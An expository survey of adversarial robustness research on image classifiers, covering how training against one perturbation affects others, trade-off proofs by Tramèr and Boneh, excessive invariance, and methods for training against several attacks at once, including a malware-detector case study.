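In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tabulated how training on one attack helps or harms resistance to others, as preparation for a method of training on many attacks. They took a CIFAR-10 model already trained on ℓ∞ noise, trained it further on one attack after another, with three passes through the data for each, and measured how accuracy under the other attacks changed each time.

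Training on Gabor noise, a pattern of short, wavy stripes, helped the most, improving resistance to several types of noise and to elastic deformation. Training on ℓ1 noise also improved resistance to many other attacks. Training on the JPEG attack reduced resistance to other attacks the most, and training on a wood-grain pattern also reduced resistance to many of them. Summed over all pairs of training and test attacks, the losses were slightly larger than the gains.

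Resistance often transferred in only one direction. Training on noise with an ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit improved resistance to most of the more visible changes, such as snow and blur, but training on most of those changes weakened resistance to noise. Training on ℓ∞ noise also helped against ℓ2 noise, while training on ℓ2 noise weakened resistance to ℓ∞ noise.

Harm means something different here than in the earlier results, because the comparison is with a model that already resisted ℓ∞ noise. Training that model on wood grain may make it lose some of that resistance but still leave it better protected than a model without adversarial training. This may also explain why ℓ2 training looks harmful here, even though Kang and colleagues found it only slightly less effective than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks.

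The order of training also complicates the results, because a stage that follows a damaging one may appear helpful partly by undoing the damage. Three passes are also very few, and training on the Pixel attack even lowered the model's resistance to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had not yet converged. The map is useful for choosing pairs to test, but a longer experiment that starts from an untreated model could change some of its entries.

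### Pixel noise and altered program files

Attackers can also alter a malicious program until a malware detector accepts it as harmless. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), Li, Akil and Bertino tested a detector that converts each Windows program into an image and classifies the image. Its operators retrain it monthly on a fixed set of older programs and 500 newer ones to keep up with new malware.

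The researchers attacked the detector in two ways. The first attack used PGD, with full knowledge of the detector, to add faint noise to the image. The noisy image need not correspond to a program that runs. The second attack, MalGuise, alters the program file itself. It reroutes some of the program's function calls through added code that includes instructions with no effect, so the program still works. Without access to the detector's internals, MalGuise uses only the scores the detector returns to search for the combination of changes that lowers the score most.

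They then trained versions of the detector on each attack and ran both attacks against every version. For a fair comparison, they used only malware that every version detected before the attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over five months and three false-alarm rate settings. Lower is better for the defender.

| Training | Pixel noise up to 2 | Pixel noise up to 8 | Altered files |
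|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Pixel noise up to 2 | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% |
| Pixel noise up to 8 | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| Altered files | 100% | 100% | 5.1% |

Each kind of training worked against its own attack. Training on altered files reduced the success of fresh MalGuise attacks from 12.9% to 5.1%, even though those files were made against the undefended detector before training began. But neither kind reliably protected against the other attack. Across all six versions trained on pixel noise, two of which are in the table, altered files succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. Success rates varied so much from month to month that these differences probably mean little.

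Even a stronger attack of the same type overcame much of the protection. Training on changes of up to 2 on the 255-point scale reduced the success rate of attacks of that size to 3.2%, but attacks of up to 8 still succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training on weak noise therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will resist stronger noise, let alone altered files.

Li and colleagues suggest that MalGuise had a low success rate against the undefended detector because its small, scattered changes largely disappear as the network processes the image. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against another detector, which reads the program's bytes directly, so the results might differ for a detector of that kind. Training on altered files showed no benefit against pixel noise. The test could not have revealed a harm, because pixel noise already fooled the undefended detector every time.

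## Why resisting one perturbation can weaken a model against another

Training classifiers on images with faint adversarial noise made them more vulnerable to small patches placed on faces and worse at recognising shifted digits. Researchers have found two ways this can happen. If a classifier stops relying on evidence that one attack can change, it has to rely more on other evidence, which may be easier for another attack to change. A classifier may also learn to ignore changes large enough to turn one class into another, such as a 3 into a 5.

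### An invented example with three regions

Suppose a system checks whether a photograph shows a particular employee. It scores three regions of the face, and each region scores +1 on an ordinary photograph of the employee. The system multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and accepts the face if the total is positive. The weights are 0.6 for the eyes and 0.2 each for the mouth and forehead.

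A disguise sets the evidence from one region to −3. Glasses affect the eyes, lipstick the mouth and a hat the forehead. With glasses, the total is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.2 + 0.2 = −1.4, so the system rejects the employee. With lipstick or a hat, the total is +0.2, so the system still accepts the employee.

The operator then retrains the system on photographs of the employee in glasses. The weight on the eyes falls to 0, and the other two weights rise to 0.5 each.

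| Weights | No disguise | Glasses | Lipstick | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | +1 | −1.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| After retraining (0, 0.5, 0.5) | +1 | +1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Three equal weights | +1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Five regions with equal weights | +1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Glasses no longer fool the classifier, but lipstick and hats now do. Disguising a region with weight w changes its contribution from w to −3w, so the total falls from 1 to 1 − 4w, which is positive only if w is below a quarter. The three weights add up to 1, so they can't all be below a quarter, and at least one disguise will work however the classifier is trained.

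The system could resist any single disguise in two ways. It could use more regions, such as the nose and chin. Five regions with equal weights of 0.2 would be enough, whereas with four weights of 0.25 a disguise could bring the total to exactly zero. Or it could keep the three regions and take a majority vote, so that a region with evidence of −3 counts no more than one with −1. One disguise would then change only one of the three votes. Neither system would recognise an employee wearing both glasses and a hat.

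### Two ways of counting errors

Tramèr and Boneh use two measures to compare defences against several attacks. Average error is the mean of the error rates under each attack. Worst-of-several error is the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeds.

For the employee's photograph, retraining raised the average error from one third to two thirds, because two of the three disguises now fool the classifier instead of one. The worst-of-several error stayed at 100%, because an attacker who can choose the disguise still has one that works.

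The two measures can also differ when each attack works on only some people. If glasses fool a system for 10% of people and a hat fools it for 10%, the average error is 10%. The worst-of-several error is 10% if they are the same people and 20% if they are all different. The worst-of-several error can never be lower than the average error, because an attacker who can choose between attacks does at least as well as one who always uses the same attack. Any minimum that researchers prove for the average error therefore also applies to the worst-of-several error.

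### A proof that no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, no classifier of any design can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise. Their proof uses an artificial task adapted from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability, and consists of two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, which equals the class with probability p and otherwise has the opposite sign.
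- Many weak features, which are random numbers with a variance of 1. Their mean is slightly above zero for class +1 and equally far below zero for class −1.

For example, let p be 0.95, and let there be 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.2 or −0.2 depending on the class. Each feature's sign matches the class only about 58% of the time. Their sum has a mean of 20 or −20 and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign matches the class 97.7% of the time.

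The ℓ∞ attack can change every feature by up to 0.4, which is twice the mean of a weak feature. The ℓ1 attack can make changes that total 2. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take an input of class +1. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 0.4 from every weak feature and leaves the strong one alone. The mean of the weak features falls from 0.2 to −0.2 and their variance stays the same, so they now look exactly like the weak features of class −1.
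2. Take an input of class −1. The ℓ1 attacker reverses the sign of the strong feature, which uses up the whole limit of 2. The strong feature now looks exactly like that of class +1.
3. Both attacked inputs now combine a strong feature typical of class +1 with weak features typical of class −1. They follow the same probability distribution, so nothing in them reveals which class they came from.
4. If a classifier answers +1 for a share a of these inputs, it is right on a share a of those from class +1 and 1 − a of those from class −1. The two shares add up to 1.
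5. The same holds in mirror image, when the ℓ∞ attacker starts from class −1 and the ℓ1 attacker from class +1.
6. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack plus accuracy under the ℓ1 attack is therefore exactly 1. The average error is one half, and a cleverer attack within the same limits can only raise it.

The table shows how this works for four rules. Every column except the last gives accuracy, and each attacker makes the most harmful change the limit allows.

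| Rule | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% | 50.7% |
| Both, weighted for the best clean accuracy | 99.2% | 5.7% | 87.3% | 53.5% |
| Always answer +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists ℓ∞ noise well, because a change of 0.4 can't flip the sign of a value of 1. One that uses only the weak features resists ℓ1 noise well, because a total change of 2 lowers their sum only from 20 to 18. But no classifier has a lower average error across the two attacks than one that ignores the input. Combining the first two in an ensemble doesn't help, because the ensemble is also a classifier and the proof covers every classifier.

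The conflict arises because the two limits allow different changes. Reversing all 100 weak features takes a total change of 40, which is 20 times the ℓ1 limit. The gap grows with the number of features. With 10,000 weak features of mean 0.02, which are just as reliable together, an ℓ∞ attacker needs to change each by only 0.04, but an ℓ1 attacker would need a total change of 400. The same conflict could arise with photographs, which have many thousands of pixel values, if a classifier relies on many faint clues.

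The same conflict appears in the penalties that adversarial training puts on a linear classifier's weights. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations favours a few strong features, while training against ℓ1 perturbations favours spreading the weight over many. Tramèr and Boneh's proof extends to other pairs of dual norms (measures of size related in the same way as ℓ∞ and ℓ1), but not to ℓ2, which is its own dual.

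### Noise and shifts

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. They arranged the features in a grid, like pixels, and added random variation to the strong feature. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so a rotation or shift matters only because it can move the strong feature to one of N positions. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49.

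A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring those 49 positions and using only the remaining weak features, but ℓ∞ noise can reverse these features. Relying on the strong feature instead protects against the noise, but lets the attacker use a shift to swap that feature with a weak one. The attacker can usually find a value among the 49 positions that looks like the strong feature of the other class, and the displaced strong feature is hard to spot among so many noisy values.

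The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Tramèr and Boneh estimated the minimum numerically for 49 positions and at least 200 weak features. One classifier can keep its error below 10% under the noise, and a different one can do the same under the shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

This model of a shift gives the attacker more control than a real shift would. In the proof, the attacker can swap two features and leave the rest in place, whereas a real shift moves the whole picture. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that rotations and shifts are easy to detect in CIFAR-10 photographs because they leave black pixels at the edges.

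*Can We Have It All?* (Kamath et al., 2021) proves another trade-off, between resistance to ℓ∞ noise and resistance to rotations or shifts, in a simple statistical setting. It also provides some evidence from real networks, whose resistance to rotations and shifts dropped progressively as they were trained on larger pixel changes. Because the decline was steady, it doesn't depend on a single choice of noise level.

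### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training rewards a classifier for giving the same answer under every permitted change. This is a mistake if some of those changes alter the true class.

After retraining, the three-region system accepts the employee in glasses because the eyes no longer count. It would also accept a stranger whose mouth and forehead are similar to the employee's but whose eyes give evidence of −3. The original weights would have rejected this stranger with a score of −1.4. The majority vote would accept the stranger too, because the stranger's three numbers are the same as those for the employee in glasses.

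Researchers call this excessive invariance. An attacker can exploit it with an invariance-based adversarial example, an input altered so that a person would put it in a different class but the classifier's answer stays the same.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the idea using networks that had no adversarial training. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer contains 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that don't affect its prediction. They combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They attributed this to the standard training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using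 all the evidence once some of it is enough.

Adversarial training can make a classifier more likely to ignore changes that alter the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which no perturbation can change but which makes the classifier useless. A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above one half. This removes most ℓ∞ noise, but it can also make a 1 identical to a picture that people read as a 4, if the strokes that distinguish them are faint enough.

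Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the effect on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the test digit to look more like that digit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. When the program could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 21 of the 100 digits. With a limit of 0.4, they did so for 37.

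The researchers then tested classifiers only on the digits for which people had changed their answer, and counted the new answer as correct. The table compares a network that had no adversarial training to one trained on ℓ∞ noise of up to 0.3. The first row shows the usual test, in which the original label is correct.

| Test | Untreated | Trained on ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise attack, up to 0.3 per pixel | 0% | 92% |
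| Digits that people relabelled, up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% |
| Digits that people relabelled, up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% |
| Digits that people relabelled, about 26 pixels changed | 80% | 56% |

The adversarially trained network resisted noise very well but recognised none of the altered digits made within its training limit. The network without this training also got most of them wrong, so adversarial training worsened an existing weakness. The samples are small, but the researchers saw the same trend when they trained a series of networks with increasing limits. Even a network trained on changes smaller than 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than one with no defence.

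Excessive invariance can even undermine a mathematical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues had built a digit classifier and proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, it gives the original label under every change of up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the change. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

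A smaller limit doesn't solve the problem, because the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to how different they look to people. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is an ℓ2 change of 19, yet random noise of the same ℓ2 size is invisible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will miss the pineapple, while one that resists only smaller changes may fail on noise that nobody can see. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a distance measure that always agreed with people would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any picture by finding the closest of a few labelled examples, one from each class.

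### Why ordinary test pictures don't reveal the problem

A classifier that ignores important differences can still do well on normal test pictures. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with what they call overly robust features, which predict the label in a particular dataset and survive large changes, but don't define the class. In the standard set of handwritten digits, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. Noise of up to 0.4 per pixel doesn't change that number much, but plenty of pictures with as many bright pixels are not 8s.

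They illustrate this with another artificial task. The true class depends only on the sign of a feature whose value is +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, which is +1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign in the training and test data, but only because the data was curated. Training against changes of up to 0.99 leads the classifier to favour the second feature, since no permitted change can reverse its sign. The classifier then gets almost perfect scores on both clean and attacked data. But an attacker can reverse the sign of the first feature with a change of just over 0.5, which changes the true class but not the classifier's answer.

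More varied training data can help, because it weakens such accidental clues. When Tramèr and colleagues combined noise with small rotations and shifts in training, their digit classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered digits. The classifiers trained on large noise still did worse than an undefended network.

Engineers can also design a network to be invariant to a specific kind of change. Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, did this for rotations and reflections with a layer that discards an object's orientation but keeps all other information about its shape. The network resisted invariance-based attacks. This approach works because rotations, unlike a disguise such as lipstick, have a precise mathematical description.

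The evidence for larger photographs is mixed. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, gradually changed a photograph of a goose into one that looks like a terrier, choosing each step so that the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence. This worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They then measured the average confidence in the original class over blends of the starting photograph and two such altered ones. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, which has a different design.

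Adversarial training helped both networks by another measure. The altered photographs that fooled the trained versions were less similar to the target, and those that fooled the trained DeiT-S contained visible traces of the original. These networks had trained only on changes of up to 4 on the 255-point scale, much fainter than the noise in the digit experiments.

Some standard tests may reward excessive invariance. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 pictures by changing pixel values by up to 8 on the 255-point scale. From a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. The usual score still treats that label as the correct answer, so a classifier that agrees with people on these pictures is marked wrong.

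### How far the proofs apply to real images

Tramèr and Boneh proved this trade-off for artificial data much simpler than photographs, and they don't claim that real classifiers must face it. They say such results need not mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice, and suggest that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that behave like the features in the proof.

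Human face recognition is the best evidence that the trade-off is avoidable for disguises. Most people can recognise a friend in glasses, lipstick or a hat, and getting used to the glasses doesn't make the hat more confusing. Faces must therefore contain enough information to identify someone despite any of the three disguises, as in the five-region system. This doesn't prove that a network can learn to use that information from the available training photographs.

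Networks have also done better on real photographs than the proof would allow on its artificial task. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 classifier trained on ℓ1 noise had an average error of about 40% under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, whereas guessing among the ten classes would give 90%, so CIFAR-10 photographs must contain some features that survive both attacks at those strengths. When they trained models on several attacks, they also found that most pictures resisted either all of the attacks or none, which suggests that some pictures are easier to defend.

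It is less clear how much the defences overlap. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) reports that, on four image datasets, none of the successful ℓ1 changes stayed within the ℓ∞ limit and none of the ℓ∞ changes stayed within the ℓ1 limit. This matches the proof, in which the two attacks alter different features. But *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports that training a CIFAR-10 network on a single attack brought the directions of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes closer together. After training, nearly all lay within a space of about 250 dimensions, out of a picture's 3,072. If different attacks push a picture in similar directions, one defence may help against several.

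Some attacks may not involve informative features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained copies of the same network from different random starting weights and checked whether an attack on one also affected the others. Attacks that change a real pattern in the data should affect them all. Many of the weakest successful attacks affected only the network they were made for, so they seem to exploit its individual quirks. Adversarial training protected well against these attacks. The proofs give no reason to expect that removing such quirks weakens a network against other attacks, because the network doesn't have to give up any useful evidence.

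The proof for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise also depends on the exact limits, because it requires an ℓ∞ attacker who can fully reverse the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh show that if the attacker can move them only three quarters of the way, one classifier can resist both attacks at least 65% of the time, even with a slightly larger ℓ1 limit of 3. That classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, so a large change to that feature has no more effect than a small one, as in the majority vote.

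An attacker who combines the two kinds of noise can still defeat it. Two thirds of the ℓ∞ limit is enough to bring the mean of the weak features to zero, and one third of the ℓ1 limit to set the strong feature to zero. The input then contains no information about its class, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

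## Training on several attacks at once, or for attacks not yet known

An engineer who expects more than one kind of attack can run all of them during training. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some pairs of attacks on artificial data, defending against one conflicts with defending against the other. The conflict is less severe on real photographs, and researchers have tried several ways of training classifiers to resist multiple attacks on them. They have also tried to prepare classifiers for unknown attacks.

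### Averaging the attacks or taking the worst

Tramèr and Boneh tested two simple strategies. In both, the program runs each attack separately on a training picture, so three attacks give three altered copies. The "average" strategy trains on all the copies with equal weight. The "max" strategy trains only on the copy with the highest loss. Writing S₁ to Sₙ for the sets of changes that the n attacks may make, the two objectives are

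average: min over θ of E [ (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

max: min over θ of E [ max over i of max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Suppose the three copies of a picture have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. Under the average strategy, lowering the 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the training loss as much as lowering the 2.0 to 1.7. Under the max strategy, only the 2.0 counts. The average strategy therefore trains for low average error over the attacks, and the max strategy for high worst-of-several accuracy. With n attacks, both need about n times as much computation for the attacks as ordinary adversarial training.

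Training against ℓ1 noise also required a better attack. At each step, the ℓ1 version of PGD changes only the value with the steepest slope, which is very slow in a picture with 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh instead changed a fixed share of the values at each step, choosing those with the steepest slopes and skipping any that were already as dark or bright as possible.

The table gives worst-of-several accuracy. "Rotations" includes small shifts. The ceiling is the score a model would get if it resisted each attack as well as a model trained on that attack alone, and if its failures under the different attacks fell on the same pictures as much as possible.

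| Pictures and attacks | Best model trained on one attack | Average strategy | Max strategy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| Digits, ℓ∞ and rotations | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| Digits, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 6.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% |

Training on several attacks beat training on one in every case but always fell short of the ceiling. The improvement was very large where rotations were involved, and the reason for the shortfall was not always the same.

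On CIFAR-10, the max-trained model got 65.7% of pictures right under ℓ∞ noise, compared with 71.0% for a model trained on that noise alone. Under ℓ1 noise it got 62.5% right, compared with 66.2% for a model trained only on ℓ1 noise. It withstood both kinds of noise on 61.1% of pictures, 5.1 points below the ceiling of 66.2%. Of that gap, 3.7 points come from its weaker resistance to ℓ1 noise, and the other 1.4 from pictures it got right under ℓ1 noise but not under ℓ∞ noise.

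With rotations, the proportions are reversed. The model lost only 1.4 points of its resistance to ℓ∞ noise, and most of the shortfall comes from pictures it classified correctly under noise but not under rotation. That part need not be a trade-off, since the ceiling assumes an overlap between failures that may be impossible to achieve. But resistance to rotations did drop, from 82.5% to 75.2%.

Some of this loss seems to come from the training method rather than the photographs. A program could check each photograph for the black edges that rotation leaves. It would send photographs with these edges to the rotation-trained model and the rest to the noise-trained model. This would match each model's accuracy on its own attack, for an average of 76.8%. The jointly trained models averaged 73.0% and 72.4%, so neither had learned this simple rule. Both had reached 100% accuracy in training, which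 Tramèr and Boneh suspect was partly memorisation.

The result on digits with three kinds of noise was much worse, partly because of gradient masking. The jointly trained models learned the same brightness threshold as the ℓ∞-trained digit classifier. This threshold stops ℓ∞ noise but only masks the gradients that ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD follow. A model trained on ℓ∞ noise alone had a lower loss under ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD than the models trained on those attacks. Training can therefore reward masking even when it uses a strong attack with many steps. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on attacks that need no gradient, which would take far more computation.

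### Combining the attacks inside each step

In the average and max strategies, each attack searches by itself. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the three searches into one, which they called multi steepest descent:

1. Compute the slope of the loss for every value in the picture.
2. Make three candidate changes from the same point. The ℓ∞ candidate moves every value by the same amount, the ℓ2 candidate moves each value in proportion to its slope, and the ℓ1 candidate moves only between 5 and 20 values, those with the steepest slopes.
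3. Bring each candidate back within its own limit.
4. Compute the loss for all three and keep the candidate with the highest.
5. Repeat from there. Maini and colleagues used 50 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on digits.

The search can begin by brightening a few pixels and later switch to a faint haze if that raises the loss more. The change it keeps always stays within one of the three limits, so switching gives the attacker no extra allowance. Each step computes the gradient only once, though it computes the loss three times. Training takes roughly twice as long as adversarial training on one attack.

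On CIFAR-10, this gave a worst-of-several accuracy of 47.0% over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise, compared with 40.6% for the average strategy and 34.9% for max. On digits it gave 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for average. Maini and colleagues concluded that the two simpler strategies are unreliable because which one does better depends on the dataset.

It is unclear how much better the merged search is than the max strategy. A model trained by merged search with the CIFAR-10 limits that Tramèr and Boneh had used scored 63.2%, only 2.1 points above the max strategy. On digits the merged search led by more, 65.2% to 52.4%. But these comparisons used no restarts and fewer attacks than the fuller test, in which the same merged-search digit model scored 58.4%.

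Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, later compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with almost the same limits as Maini and colleagues. They reported 44.0% for the max strategy, 43.9% for multi steepest descent and 40.1% for the average strategy. The max strategy's score was nine points higher than before, so a large part of the original gap probably came from the difficulty of tuning it. Maini and colleagues had also seen this difficulty on digits, where max passed 40% with only a tenth of the settings they tried, while multi steepest descent passed 50% with about four tenths of them. Multi steepest descent still takes less computation than max and is easier to tune.

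For the small network in this comparison, the ceiling on the worst-of-several score was 48.1%, the accuracy under ℓ∞ noise of a model trained only on that noise. The max strategy came within about four points of that ceiling, but it got only 48.6% of pictures right under ℓ1 noise, compared with 59.5% for a model trained only on ℓ1 noise. A worst-of-several score can therefore be close to its ceiling even when accuracy against one of the attacks is well below what training on that attack alone achieves.

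### Fine-tuning a model that already resists one attack

Training a large network from scratch against three attacks takes a lot of computation. Croce and Hein found that a little more training is often enough if the network already resists one kind of noise. They also showed that one of the three attacks can usually be left out.

Their argument starts from a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary with all correctly classified inputs on one side. If two altered versions of a picture are both on the correct side, so is every point on the straight line between them. A linear classifier that resists all permitted ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes therefore also resists every blend of the two. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits (8 on the 255-point scale for ℓ∞, and 12 for ℓ1 on a scale from 0 to 1), these blends include every ℓ2 change of up to about 0.6, while the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes alone include only those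 up to 0.22. The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5, so training on ℓ2 noise should be unnecessary.

Neural networks aren't linear, but they behave enough like linear models for this to work. When Maini and colleagues removed the ℓ2 candidate from their method in a test on digits, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell by only 2 points.

Croce and Hein's method uses either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ1 attack on each batch, chosen at random with a probability proportional to the attack's current success rate. If the ℓ1 attack causes errors on 60% of pictures and the ℓ∞ attack on 40%, each batch has a 60% chance of using ℓ1. One pass through the CIFAR-10 data took 160 seconds on a small network, compared with 306 for multi steepest descent, 466 for the max strategy and 151 for training on ℓ∞ noise alone.

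They applied this to some of the most robust networks then available, using three passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet.

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ noise | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, trained on ℓ∞ noise | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
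| The same after fine-tuning | 36.4% | 51.3% | 28.4% | 26.7% |

Accuracy under ℓ1 noise showed a large gain after little training, and accuracy under ℓ2 noise rose even though the fine-tuning used no ℓ2 attacks. However, accuracy under ℓ∞ noise fell by 11.3 points on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the same network on ℓ1 noise alone, accuracy under that noise reached 70.2%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ noise fell to 33.9%. Including ℓ∞ attacks in the fine-tuning therefore preserved much of the original defence. The method also needs a network that is already robust, as it worked poorly on one with ordinary training.

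Leaving ℓ2 attacks out of training is safe only while the ℓ2 limit is small. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised this limit from 0.5 to 1.5, well beyond what the blends cover. As expected from the geometry, a small network trained from scratch by Croce and Hein's method then scored lower than the max strategy, which does train on ℓ2 noise (25.5% against 35.6%).

### Results since 2024

Jiang and Singh noticed that a single pass of fine-tuning on ℓ1 noise removes much of a network's resistance to ℓ∞ noise. To slow this loss, their method attacks each picture in both ways. If the network still classifies the picture correctly under ℓ∞ noise, the method penalises any difference between the network's probabilities on the two attacked versions, which pulls the answer under ℓ1 noise towards the correct answer under ℓ∞ noise. It adds this penalty to the loss on the worse of the two attacks. When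 training from scratch, it also mixes in the part of an ordinary training update that points in a similar direction to the adversarial update.

On the large CIFAR-10 network in the table above, the new method reached 53.3%, against 51.6% for Croce and Hein's method in the same test. On ImageNet, the figures were 29.1% and 23.4%, with clean accuracy 2.4 points lower. For a small network trained from scratch, the new method scored 44.6% and the max strategy 44.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

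The ceiling for the large CIFAR-10 network is 65.6%. The best of these results is 12 points below it, a much wider gap than for the small network. The short fine-tuning may explain some of the gap, since Croce and Hein found that more passes steadily improved the worst-of-several score.

Two 2026 papers report further gains. *S2O* adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights and reports that this improves Jiang and Singh's method too. *Robust CurveMoE* uses several expert networks, taken from a curve that connects trained models in the space of possible weights, and a router that decides how to use them for each picture. Its worst-of-several accuracy over the three norms was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 15.21% for multi steepest descent. On 100 classes from ImageNet, the scores were 39.65% and 35.84%. Robust CurveMoE also did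 better under each norm separately and on clean pictures, so it didn't improve one defence by weakening another. These scores can't be compared with the CIFAR-10 results because telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling 10 apart.

Many published defences still train on a single norm, and their headline scores don't show how much weaker they are under other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 points lower under the worst of several norms than under ℓ∞ noise, and the ℓ∞-trained models were consistently weakest against ℓ1 noise. Averaging over the norms would have shown a drop of only 12.3 points.

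### Choosing among twenty-one attacks

Running three attacks on every batch is practical, but running 21 is slow. In tests by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on every attack at every step took about 13 hours, compared with 40 minutes for one attack per step. An engineer who uses one attack per step then has to choose which to use next.

Wang and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to good ones. Each attack is a machine, and each training step is a play. The payout has two parts:

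- How quickly the loss under that attack has been falling over its most recent uses. The program takes logarithms of the losses, so that attacks with large losses don't dominate.
- What happened to the losses under the other attacks in the meantime. If the loss under blur rose between two uses of blur, and half of the steps in between used the JPEG attack, the JPEG attack gets half of the blame.

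The program converts the rewards into probabilities, adds a bonus for attacks it has rarely used, and draws the next attack at random. The second part of the reward uses the kind of information in Wang and colleagues' map of helpful and harmful pairs, but updates it throughout training.

They fine-tuned a small network on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise and 18 more visible changes, including snow, fog, a wood-grain pattern and a kaleidoscope effect. In the average accuracy below, the three kinds of noise together count for half. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, snow, blur and fog count for half instead.

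| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.51% | 40.20% |
| Random choice of attack | 51.41% | 55.91% |
| Fixed order | 51.23% | 53.03% |
| All attacks at every step, averaged | 51.46% | 56.33% |
| Bandit | 51.79% | 57.76% |

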